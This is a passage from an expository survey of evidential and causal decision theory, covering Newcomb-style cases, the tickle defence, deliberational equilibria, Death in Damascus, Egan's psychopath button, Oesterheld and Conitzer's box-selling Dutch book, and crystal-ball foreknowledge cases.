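A defender of the weak thesis could say you must lose sight of the prediction at the moment you decide. Hieronymi responds with a variant in which you pay the neuroscientists to make you decide to walk every morning at 7:30. One morning the weather is dreary and the coffee is warm, so you decide to stay on the couch. You remain confident that they will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think you may as well go. It seems unnecessary to suppose that you briefly lost confidence in them.

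On this account, a decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do will affect that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but it makes no sense to decide whether to develop the illness. The walk, by contrast, is certain but does depend on your decision. You are certain of it partly because you are certain how you will decide.

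One could object that people are ordinarily certain what they will do only because they have already decided. Hieronymi therefore describes someone whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend's judgment and believes the prediction, but she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. She still has to think the decision through, and as she comes to see those reasons, her trust in her friend should grow.

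Predictions cause trouble when they conflict with what the agent thinks it should do. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, thinks he should write a review but predicts that he won't. Hieronymi suggests that he either find a way to make himself write it, such as a side bet, or decline the invitation. He can't rely on himself, but this is ordinary weakness of will and doesn't show that predicting and deciding are incompatible.

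Hieronymi's examples create a problem for EDT, although she isn't writing about EDT or CDT. If you are certain that you will walk, staying at home has a probability of zero, so the usual ratio for the probability of an outcome given that you stay at home is undefined. EDT then has to get these probabilities from somewhere else. The principle of intervention avoids this problem because an agent following it considers what would happen if something from outside set the act, which is defined however unlikely the act is.

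### The tickle defence

An agent can also know something about the causes of its choice, and this may remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. Eells's tickle defence, for example, holds that a smoker has already learned about the lesion from her craving. It replaces the arrow from the lesion to smoking with one from the lesion to the craving and another from the craving to smoking.

The earlier figures fit this story if 87.5% of people with the lesion and 12.5% of people without it have the craving, and if 90% of people with the craving and 10% of people without it smoke. In a population of 1,000, 175 people have both the lesion and the craving, and 100 have only the craving. Someone who notices the craving should therefore be about 64% confident that she has the lesion, which puts her risk of cancer at about 34%. Among people with the craving, the lesion is equally common in smokers and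 non-smokers, so her risk is the same whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, smoking now has a value of about −24 and abstaining about −34, so smoking is ahead by 10, as it is under CDT.

The defence fails if the lesion also influences smoking other than through the craving. Suppose that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the lesion smoke and 60% of those without it do. A woman who knows she has the craving should then put her risk of cancer at about 38% if she smokes and 13% if she abstains, so under EDT she should again abstain. Neal's variant, in which the lesion affects people's decision rules, has this structure. The defence also fails if she can't tell how strong her craving is.

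Eells thought that neither failure could affect a rational agent. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by influencing the beliefs and desires from which she works out what is best. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence of the cause, so she would have no evidential reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls the more general version of this argument the metatickle defence.

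Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. Huttegger responds that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, as followed by agents who are able to use them.

### Deliberating until the theories agree

The metatickle defence assumes that the agent finishes deliberating with the relevant self-knowledge, but does not explain how the agent acquires it. Brian Skyrms modelled the process and found that the agent could get stuck.

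In his model, the agent has a probability for taking both boxes, and keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently has the higher conditional expected utility. The advantage of taking one box is

$1,000,000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)] − $1,000

With a 90% predictor, the gap between the two conditional probabilities starts at 80 percentage points. The advantage disappears when the gap falls to 0.1 points. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do, because by then it has learned its inclinations.

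An undecided agent therefore first leans towards taking one box. As it becomes nearly certain of taking one box, the gap falls below 0.1 points and taking both looks better. But as it leans back towards both boxes, the gap widens and one box looks better again. It settles where the two acts are equally good, almost sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up taking both.

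Huttegger instead assumes that the gap shrinks because the agent keeps reflecting on its own attitudes, whether or not it is becoming certain of an act, and that the gap does not widen again. Suppose each round of reflection halves the gap. After nine rounds it is still about 0.16 points, and the agent leans towards taking one box. After ten it is about 0.08 points, and from then on taking both boxes looks better, so the agent reverses direction and becomes certain that it will take both. Skyrms's agent stops reflecting when two acts look equally good. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there if its act would still be evidence about the boxes.

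The result depends on deliberation uncovering nearly all the evidence that the act would provide. Huttegger says this happens when the agent acts with *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts as correct. It doesn't happen if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can learn by reflecting. Such an agent believes that hidden factors influence its choice and may take one box.

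That exception covers much of what made Newcomb's problem interesting. Reflection has to remove almost the entire correlation before EDT stops recommending one box. Neal's statistical predictors use traits that people don't know about themselves, and a predictor could test its accuracy on people who had deliberated as long as they liked. If it was still right 90% of the time about people like the agent, the agent would have no reason to expect reflection to remove the correlation. Huttegger thinks such an agent is in an uncomfortable position whichever theory it follows, because something other than its reasons is affecting what it does. But the agent still has to choose, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices.

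### Finding the agent's options in its beliefs

All these theories start from a list of options drawn up in advance. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, wants to derive the list from the agent's own view of the world. He requires the model to include everything the agent reasons about, even itself and its acts, and to leave out anything the agent is certain won't happen. The strong thesis violates the first requirement by leaving out the agent's opinions about its acts. Herrmann thinks that Joyce and Hájek violate the second, because they hold that an agent can be certain it won't perform an act and still be able to perform it.

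Herrmann proposes that an agent sees something as under its control if the probability of each alternative follows that alternative's desirability. In his example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. He wants to fight if Apollo is alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. Before he decides, he can ask the prophetess Phoebe, who never errs but might not answer. If Hyperion controls whether he fights, learning that Artemis will join in should make him certain that he won't. If he had no control over it, the same news would make fighting less attractive without making it less likely.

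The strict version of the test requires that, for each alternative, the agent might learn something that would make that alternative the best one and raise its probability to 1. (For the alternative the agent already prefers, this can mean learning nothing new.) A looser version, for partial control, requires only that the probability rise. Herrmann applies the looser version to Vavova's example, from a reply to Hájek, of a runner who might give up on a marathon even if she decides to run it.

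On this account, an agent's probabilities for its acts come from its probabilities for what it may learn before it decides. If Hyperion thinks there is a 30% chance that Phoebe will tell him Artemis is coming, and he will fight unless she does, he should be 70% confident that he will fight. This resembles Spohn's explanation of the remark about shorts, except that Herrmann applies it to a decision already under way. It also answers Levi's argument about bets. As Levi says, an agent who knows its preferences is certain what it will do at the end of deliberation, but until then it can be uncertain because it may still learn something that would change its mind.

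Herrmann accepts that this leaves no final moment at which the agent has all its information and could still choose differently. He thinks we don't need one, since deliberation still makes good outcomes more likely. Levi would say that such an agent is only a "rational automaton".

Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is enough for control, and there is reason to doubt it. Imagine a patient whose doctor sees every lab result when the patient does and always picks the best treatment for him. The patient's confidence that he will receive each treatment perfectly follows its desirability, but the doctor decides. Herrmann mentions that one could strengthen the test by requiring that what the agent learns *causes* the better alternative to come about. This would exclude the patient, because the doctor would pick the same treatment even if the patient never saw the results. But the agent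 would then need causal beliefs to identify its options as well as to evaluate them.

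## What if the choice is evidence about its own effects?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that leans towards taking both boxes becomes less confident that the million is there. That lowers the value of both acts by the same amount, so taking both still looks $1,000 better. Under the $5,000 rule, leaning towards an act made it look better relative to the other. In other cases, leaning towards an act makes it look worse, so the agent has trouble settling on anything, which philosophers call *decision instability*.

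### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the standard example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) uses the story to show how an agent's view of its options can change as it deliberates. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book, which someone filled in weeks ago using reliable predictions of where the man would be. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he goes to. He knows this and can't change the book, but going to a city is evidence that the book names it.

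Suppose that survival is worth 100 to him and death 0, that travelling to Aleppo costs him 10, and that the book is right 90% of the time wherever he goes. Let *a* be his confidence that he will go to Aleppo (assuming, against Levi, that a deliberating agent can have such a probability). His confidence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. By the principle of intervention, he uses the same figure to evaluate both acts. He survives if he and Death are in different cities, so

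EU(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8a) = 10 + 80a

EU(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8a) − 10 = 80 − 80a

| Confidence that he will go to Aleppo | Confidence that Death will be there | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 80 |
| 25% | 30% | 30 | 60 |
| 43.75% | 45% | 45 | 45 |
| 75% | 70% | 70 | 20 |
| 100% | 90% | 90 | 0 |

Aleppo looks 70 better when he is sure that he will stay, and Damascus looks 90 better when he is sure that he will go. The two are equal when a is 0.4375. If he changed his mind completely at every step, he would switch between the two cities forever, but if he adjusted his confidence gradually, he would settle at a = 0.4375.

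The book doesn't change while the man deliberates. Death will be in only one of the two cities, and by the principle of opportunism the man should be in the other. But he doesn't know which city that is, and leaning towards either one gives him evidence that Death will be there. An evidential agent, by contrast, values staying at 10 and going at 0 whichever way it leans, so it stays.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act would still look best to an agent who had finally decided on it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but neither choice of city is ratifiable here. The man could toss a coin instead. If Death couldn't foresee how it would land, the man would have an even chance of surviving, and the toss would be worth 50 − 5 = 45. But Armendt warns against solving a problem by adding an option to it, and the case could be changed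 so that Death ignores the book and hunts down anyone who tosses a coin.

### The psychopath button

The man in Damascus has no good options, but *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes cases where one option seems clearly right and CDT recommends the other. In one case, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

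Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, assigns numbers to the case. Pressing the button is worth 10 to someone who isn't a psychopath and −100 to someone who is, and not pressing is worth 0. The agent is initially 1% confident that he is a psychopath. Learning that he will press would raise his confidence to 90%, and learning that he won't would lower it to 0. Given his initial beliefs, the expected value of pressing under CDT is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so he should press. Once he is sure that he will press, however, the expected value of pressing is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.

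Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. He had accepted CDT because it gives the right answer about the smoking lesion, and because he liked its advice to do whatever you expect to cause the best results. CDT's formula is supposed to implement that advice, but it ignores any evidence the act provides about which dependency hypothesis is true. This doesn't matter in the lesion case, because smoking is better by the same amount on every hypothesis. But pressing the button is better on one hypothesis and much worse on the other, so an agent can follow the formula while confidently expecting its act to cause the worse outcome. Egan considers this fatal to CDT, though he has no theory to replace it with.

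Egan objects to the principle of intervention. If Paul is a psychopath, pressing the button will kill him, and a thorough opportunist would want to take that risk into account. Egan advises Paul to refrain because of this risk, not because refraining would be good news about something already settled.

Some philosophers don't think the case shows anything new. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's examples don't either. Egan relies on the general principle that, given two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. In Death in Damascus, that principle rules out both cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Ahmed, that Egan's analysis makes every option irrational in some problems.

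### When should the agent stop deliberating?

Many causal decision theorists reply that Egan stops the calculation too early. According to James Joyce, agents should not act until they have taken into account all the relevant evidence they can get without giving anything up, including evidence about their own leanings. The figure of 8.9 was calculated for an agent who is only about 1% confident that he will press. When he notices that pressing looks better, he should become more confident that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look less attractive.

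He can continue in this way until the two options look equally good. This happens when he is 1/11, or about 9%, confident that he is a psychopath, because the possible gain of 10 is then ten times as likely as the possible loss of 100. At that point he is 10/99, or about 10%, confident that he will press. (Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, and −80 instead of −89 for pressing, but these don't follow from his assumptions.) Since the options are tied, Joyce allows the agent to pick either one. The man in Damascus can likewise pick either city once he reaches 43.75%.

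Joyce's version of CDT therefore permits pressing the button but doesn't require it. An agent who decides to press also gets new evidence as soon as he decides, and then values pressing at −89. Joyce accepts that the agent may regret his choice, but denies that this makes the choice irrational.

Arntzenius thinks that foreseeable regret does count against a decision. He wants deliberation to end in beliefs that the agent has no reason to revise. In game theory, a "mixed decision" is a decision to perform various acts with certain probabilities. Arntzenius tentatively takes these probabilities to be how confident the agent is, at the end of deliberation, that he will perform each act. In the button case, a rational agent ends up about 10% confident that he will press and has no reason to change that figure.

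Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent's rule for revising its beliefs is continuous, meaning that small changes in its initial beliefs produce only small changes in the revised ones. Arntzenius shows this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of beliefs unchanged. If there are several equilibria, he thinks the agent should be in one with the highest utility. He also thinks an ideally rational agent would start in equilibrium, since it would never have had the wrong beliefs.

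Schwarz describes a similar idea, that decision theory should sometimes recommend a state of indecision instead of an act. But the agent still has to press the button or not, and Arntzenius's theory evaluates neither act. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least". In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the proposal also miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

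Both approaches have a further problem. Suppose 990 people have the equilibrium beliefs about the button and those beliefs match the facts. One hundred of them press, including all 90 psychopaths in the group. The pressers' total is 90 × (−100) + 10 × 10 = −8,900. The total would have been 0 if nobody had pressed, and also if everyone had, because the other 900 people's gains of 10 each would have offset the psychopaths' losses. The two acts are equally good on average for the whole group, but most of those who choose to press are people whom pressing will kill. Unlike the taunt about two-boxers' winnings, this comparison holds fixed who is a psychopath, so the pressers can't say that they never had the opportunity to do better.

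Armendt thinks CDT needs neither Joyce's requirement nor Arntzenius's. On his account, CDT evaluates the options at every moment, using the beliefs the agent has then. He discusses another of Egan's examples, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim.

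At first, Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, so she expects that she would hit if she did, and shooting looks better. As she leans towards shooting, she begins to suspect that she has the lesion and would miss, so refraining looks better. But leaning towards refraining suggests that she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt argues that Egan takes CDT's advice from the first stage and judges it by Mary's beliefs at the second. If Egan's intuition is that only refraining is rational, he has stopped her deliberation at the second stage without giving a reason.

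On Armendt's view, deliberation can end because the agent is tired, has something else to do or runs out of time. The rational act is whichever looks best at that point. Finding the exact equilibrium can be difficult when there are many options or uneven payoffs, and further thought takes time and effort. An agent who sees that its deliberation is heading for a tie can therefore stop early and "just pick".

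This is a good answer to the charge that CDT commits Mary to her first conclusion, but it lets an interruption determine what is rational. The man in Damascus should go to Aleppo if he has to act when he is 30% confident that he will go there, but he should stay if he has to act a moment later, when he is 60% confident, even though his only new evidence about the book is his own wavering. Anyone who recognises the pattern may also just pick shooting or pressing, the choices Egan found irrational.

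### Comparing the regrets

In the button case, someone who is sure he will press thinks that refraining would be 89 better, whereas someone who is sure he will refrain thinks that pressing would be only 10 better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow and David Barnett have each proposed a theory that uses this difference. Both theories score each act by how much better it is than the alternative, supposing that the agent performs it, and recommend the act with the higher score.

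| | First option | Second option | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath button | Press: −89 | Refrain: −10 | Refrain |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus: −70 | Aleppo: −90 | Stay in Damascus |
| Newcomb's problem | One box: −1,000 | Both boxes: +1,000 | Take both |

These recommendations match Egan's judgment about the button and the causal decision theorist's judgment about Newcomb's problem. Gallow's version, mentioned earlier as the theory of managing the news, gives up the principle of intervention.

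Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to perform, even though that act has the best prospects given that the agent performs it. Gallow himself argues that any theory that removes instability must reject the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. Other philosophers respond to instability by abandoning CDT for another theory, such as functional decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, what to do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are, is an open problem.

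### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

An agent who does badly in Newcomb's problem or in Damascus can blame the situation. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where a causal agent chooses to lose money when it could have walked away.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. She is right 75% of the time, and he has no way of randomising that she can't predict. If he buys a box, there is therefore a 25% chance that it has money in it, so on average he loses

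$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An evidential agent buys nothing. A causal agent uses the probability that each box is full, without taking into account what buying it would indicate. Let p₁ and p₂ be his confidence that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his confidence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes must have a probability of at least one half. Buying that box has an expected value of at least

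½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so he buys it.

Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help him. Suppose he is sure that she expects him to buy something, and thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. He then thinks each box is 50% likely to be full, so buying either one looks $0.50 better than buying nothing. He can still expect to lose $0.25, because he gives each particular box a 50% chance of being full but gives whichever box he ends up buying only a 25% chance. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75.

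Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer he can pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes and knows he will buy one if she offers them. On Monday he treats his Tuesday choice like any other event he can predict, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 instead. He could have refused both deals and lost nothing. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

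The seller can exploit a causal agent who is hard to predict, because she needs only a small advantage over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. People are often at least this predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people.

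Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't predict the result. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss one, because randomising between two purchases can't look better than making the better one. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she saw one. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a causal agent would avoid it and be predictable again.

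Defenders of CDT have a better answer to the Monday deal, which is that many theories recommend different things at different times. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, for example, an evidential agent would pay in advance to commit itself to taking one box, but would take both once it had seen what was inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that seeing the contents changes the agent's situation, because its choice is then no longer evidence about them. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The defence also doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision. A version of CDT that followed the best plan from Monday would avoid the Dutch book but still buy a box in the original case.

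Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but it is a weaker argument against taking both of Newcomb's boxes. In Newcomb's problem, you know that a friend who can see inside the boxes would want you to take both. With the original offer, such a friend would always want the buyer to buy a box, since at least one is full, but the buyer doesn't know which one she would choose. Dominance therefore gives him no reason to buy either box in particular, and he buys only because of the probabilities he assigns.

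One repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider uses this. The buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy neither box, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is better on every set. The drawback is that he turns down two bets when he knows that at least one would win.

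## What if the agent already has news of the outcome?

The agents so far had evidence about things that were in place before they chose, such as a gene or a prediction. Suppose instead that an agent has a crystal ball that reliably shows an effect of the choice she is about to make. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause. An oracle or a time traveller could supply it too. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count as foreknowledge, because that knowledge comes from past winters.

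Lewis set such cases aside when he presented his version of CDT in 1981. He thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and had no firm views about them. In 1982 he wrote to Rabinowicz that it was "completely unclear" what it would be rational to do, as Price (2011) reports in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*.

Even if there are no crystal balls, many people trust psychics. Stern argues that we should be able to use decision theory to advise them, just as we can for people who think the earth is flat.

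### Kicking down your own door

Stern borrows an example from Nevin Climenhaga. Tonight a burglar will roll a 1,000-sided die to pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood. He will break down its door if he needs to and steal everything he can. Your crystal ball shows your front door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. Should you kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little?

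The causal graph has one arrow from the kick to the door and another from the burglary to the door. Suppose that a kick always works and that nothing else could bring the door down. To make the kick a proper intervention, let a coin toss decide whether you kick. Over 2,000 nights like this, we would expect:

| | Burglary, door down | No burglary, door down | No burglary, door intact |
|---|---|---|---|
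| Kick (1,000 nights) | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Don't kick (1,000 nights) | 1 | 0 | 999 |

Before you look into the ball, the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 whether you kick or not. The ball rules out the last column, the nights with no kick and no burglary. Of the 1,001 nights that remain, there is a burglary on one of the 1,000 nights when you kick, and on the only night when you don't. The coin toss has no influence on the burglar, but a kick is now much better news than no kick.

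Muggsy's two genes became correlated in the same way once he knew his height. Treating his choice as an intervention solved his problem because his choice did not affect his height, but it doesn't help here because the kick does affect the door.

This is a problem for the principle of intervention, because the probabilities of things the act doesn't affect can still change when we imagine that something from outside set the act. For example, even if a coin toss caused the kick, the kick would be evidence about the burglar.

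A similar problem arises in real statistics when an effect is already known. Underweight babies of mothers who smoke die less often than underweight babies of mothers who don't, because the other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous than smoking. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Taking up smoking would then be evidence that the baby doesn't have one of the more dangerous conditions, but it wouldn't prevent them.

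### Three ways to use the news

In Hitchcock's version of Glymour and Meek's approach, the agent first imagines intervening and then conditions on the news. In orthodox CDT, as Gallow formulates it, the agent conditions on the news first and then works out what each act would cause. The order matters only if the news is about something downstream of the act.

Suppose a burglary is worth −1,000 to you and a sore foot −1, and that before looking into the ball you thought you were as likely to kick as not. Hitchcock's method gives a burglary a probability of 0.1% if you kick and 100% if you don't. Under the orthodox method, the news raises the probability to 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%, whether or not you kick, since kicking the door doesn't affect which house the burglar chooses.

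Stern proposes a third method, which treats the news as an intervention too. You imagine that something unconnected with you or the burglar brings the door down, which removes both arrows into the door. The probability of a burglary then stays at 0.1% whatever you do.

| | P(burglary) if you kick | P(burglary) if you don't | Value of kicking | Value of not kicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, then condition | 0.1% | 100% | −2 | −1,000 |
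| Condition, then intervene | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | about −3 | about −2 |
| Treat the news as an intervention | 0.1% | 0.1% | −2 | −1 |

Hitchcock's method therefore favours kicking, while the other two favour leaving the door alone. His method keeps the idea that a choice is like a coin toss, but gives up the rule that the probabilities of things the act doesn't affect stay the same. A causal decision theorist would call this managing the news.

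It looks better in a case Egan devised. A time traveller can send fire engines to save the Library of Alexandria, or go back herself and steal one volume before the fire. She knows from history that the library burned down. Hitchcock models the outcome as a variable with three values: no volumes survive, one does, or all do. The historical record rules out the third value even if she sends the fire engines, so she does better to steal the volume.

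Stern's method gives up the standard rule that an agent should condition on exactly what it has learned. The ball showed only that the door would be down, but the method has you condition on its being down for reasons unconnected with your kick. Stern accepts that this may be the start of a new argument against CDT. He replies that a genuine choice has to be independent of anything the agent already has evidence about. While deliberating, you should therefore ignore the possibility that the door is down because you kicked it, even if you think that's likely. He claims only that causal reasoning favours leaving the door alone, not that this is the right decision.

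His rule also has an everyday use. Suppose that in a published model, smoking and a gene each cause black lungs at some later date. A test shows that your lungs are already black, and you know they will stay that way. The model has no variable for the present state of your lungs, so you have to enter the news as a fact about the future. If you condition on it, your decision about smoking will look like evidence about the gene. Treating the news as an intervention avoids this mistake, since your decision can't have made your lungs black.

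### A sticker on a present

Gallow sides with orthodox CDT and argues against Hitchcock with a case where the act doesn't affect anything you care about. On Christmas Eve there are two presents under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy.

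Suppose the toy was equally likely to be in either present and you were equally likely to choose either one. By Hitchcock's method, you are certain to get the toy if you put the sticker on your own present, and certain to get coal if you put it on your sister's. By the orthodox method, your chance of getting the toy is 50% either way, so it doesn't matter where you put the sticker.

To test these verdicts, Gallow imagines that your sister has the sticker and would have to pay $90 to put it on her own present. If you could see inside the presents, you would think paying was a waste of money, whichever present held the toy. This is the same argument as Nozick's silent friend, and an evidentialist can answer as Ahmed did, that you have evidence your sister lacks.

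The case also counts against Glymour and Meek's claim that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about whether choices are interventions. Even if your choice is an intervention, putting the sticker on your own present is better news than putting it on your sister's, though it causes nothing you care about. Gallow concludes that the two groups also disagree about what makes an act worth choosing.

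### Would you still buy the armour?

Orthodox CDT has more trouble when the news is about something the agent can influence. In the pauper's problem, you are going into battle tomorrow and could spend your life savings on armour. Your chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it. You value your life at 10 and your savings at 1. Then an oracle tells you that you will survive.

Hitchcock's and Stern's methods both imply that you will survive whatever you do, so keeping your savings is worth 11 and buying armour is worth 10. Stern reasons the same way about a smoker who learns that her lungs will blacken. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, so he thinks she may as well enjoy smoking.

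Gallow objects that you know you will survive, but not that you will survive *no matter what you do*. If you are going to buy the armour, then without it you would probably have died, and not buying would have been worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If you are not going to buy it, buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let *b* be your confidence that you will buy the armour. Then

EU(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

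EU(don't buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

Buying is better if *b* is above 20%; otherwise, not buying is. So under orthodox CDT, you should do whatever you were already fairly confident you would do, as under the $5,000 rule. Gallow regards this as a real fault in CDT, but not a new one, since CDT's recommendations also depend on the agent's predictions in cases without foreknowledge. He also thinks the figures correctly measure what each act would achieve. The armour probably saved the life of a friend who bought it and survived, while a friend who survived without it was right not to spend the money.

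An agent who holds the news fixed can get bad advice. Suppose you may take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Stern's rule permits you to take the $1, because it holds fixed that you will be $100 richer whichever you take. Gallow replies that if you saw yourself reaching for the $1, you would no longer know the prophecy was true. Deliberation can undermine foreknowledge, so an agent shouldn't always hold the news fixed.

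### Betting against a crystal ball

Some versions of CDT go wrong even when the news is about something the agent can't influence. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and a $50 ticket will pay $150 if the coin lands heads. An oracle tells you that it will land tails, so you shouldn't buy the ticket. But a version of CDT that uses the chances of each outcome gives buying it an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25, whatever the oracle has said.

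Spencer (2018) argues that the case is impossible because there could be no crystal balls. He uses the term for anything in the present that carries news of parts of the future that are still undetermined, such as magical quartz, tea leaves or the brain of a time traveller. As Gallow describes his view, if you really know that the coin will land tails, then the chance of heads is already zero, and CDT values the ticket at −$50. In the burglary example, no ball could show the door while the burglar's die roll was still undetermined.

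This saves CDT from the counterexample and preserves a simple rule that an agent's confidence should match its estimate of the present chances. But it requires denying a possibility that many philosophers accept. It also offers little guidance to someone convinced both that the coin is fair and that the ball is reliable. She still has to decide whether to buy the ticket, and on Spencer's view we can tell her only that one of her beliefs is false.

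Gallow accepts that the chance of heads is still 50%, but he changes the account of what would happen if you bought the ticket. He draws on an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet, because betting wouldn't have affected the coin. This seems true even though your chance of winning was only 50%. Gallow concludes that when we consider a different act, we should hold fixed the outcome of everything the act doesn't influence, including chance events that haven't happened yet. Since the oracle says the coin will land tails, the ticket would lose $50.

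He therefore gives up Lewis's method of working out what an act would cause, which relies only on the chances. His claim that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT applies only to versions of CDT with this change. Those versions give sensible advice about the ticket, and their only remaining dependence on predictions is the one CDT already had.

### Can evidence and causation come apart?

Price draws a more radical conclusion from bets like these. Lewis held that an agent's confidence should normally match the known chances, but that evidence from a crystal ball overrides them. Suppose you can bet for free on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Judging by the chances, heads is the better bet. But a reliable seer tells you that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when you bet. A bet on heads is then worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50, so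 by Lewis's own standards you should bet on tails.

Suppose you can also choose not to bet. The seer's news is about what happens *if you bet*, and Price argues that under Lewis's theory you should then ignore it. You would again give heads a probability of 50% and bet on heads. It would be strange if your best bet changed because you gained an option that nobody would take. Price thinks this shows a tension in Lewis's philosophy, because Lewis allowed unusual evidence to override chance but not causation.

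The argument depends on Price's assumption that you have no probability for betting, and so no probability for tails except the one half that the chances supply. A causal decision theorist can reject this assumption, because the bet is free and you therefore have good reason to expect to take it. If you are more than about 34% confident that you will bet, your overall confidence in tails is above two-thirds, and by Lewis's formula you should bet on tails, provided the dependency hypotheses are "heads" and "tails".

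Price's positive proposal doesn't depend on this argument. He models it on the philosopher Ned Hall's view of chance as an expert. On Hall's view, the chance already takes into account whatever a perfect judge of the evidence would conclude from a crystal ball, so chance can't conflict with good evidence. Price suggests treating causation in the same way, so that B depends causally on A if an expert would treat A as evidence about B when advising an agent who is deciding whether to bring A about.

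On Price's view, CDT and EDT always agree. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a genuine seer, taking one box causes the million to be there, even though the seer filled the box yesterday. Two-boxers say that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but Price says she would have been nearly a million dollars poorer. According to Gallow, Price would also say that putting the sticker on your own present causes Santa to have put the toy in it.

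The proposal seems to imply that a smoker could rid herself of the lesion by giving up cigarettes. Price answers that her choice isn't evidence about the lesion from her own point of view as she deliberates. To find out which correlations count, we can imagine assigning people to the two options at random. People assigned to abstain would have the lesion as often as people assigned to smoke, so she should smoke. A seer would foresee even a random choice, so people assigned to one box would still get rich. A statistical predictor like Neal's would predict random choices no better than chance, so Price would take both boxes.

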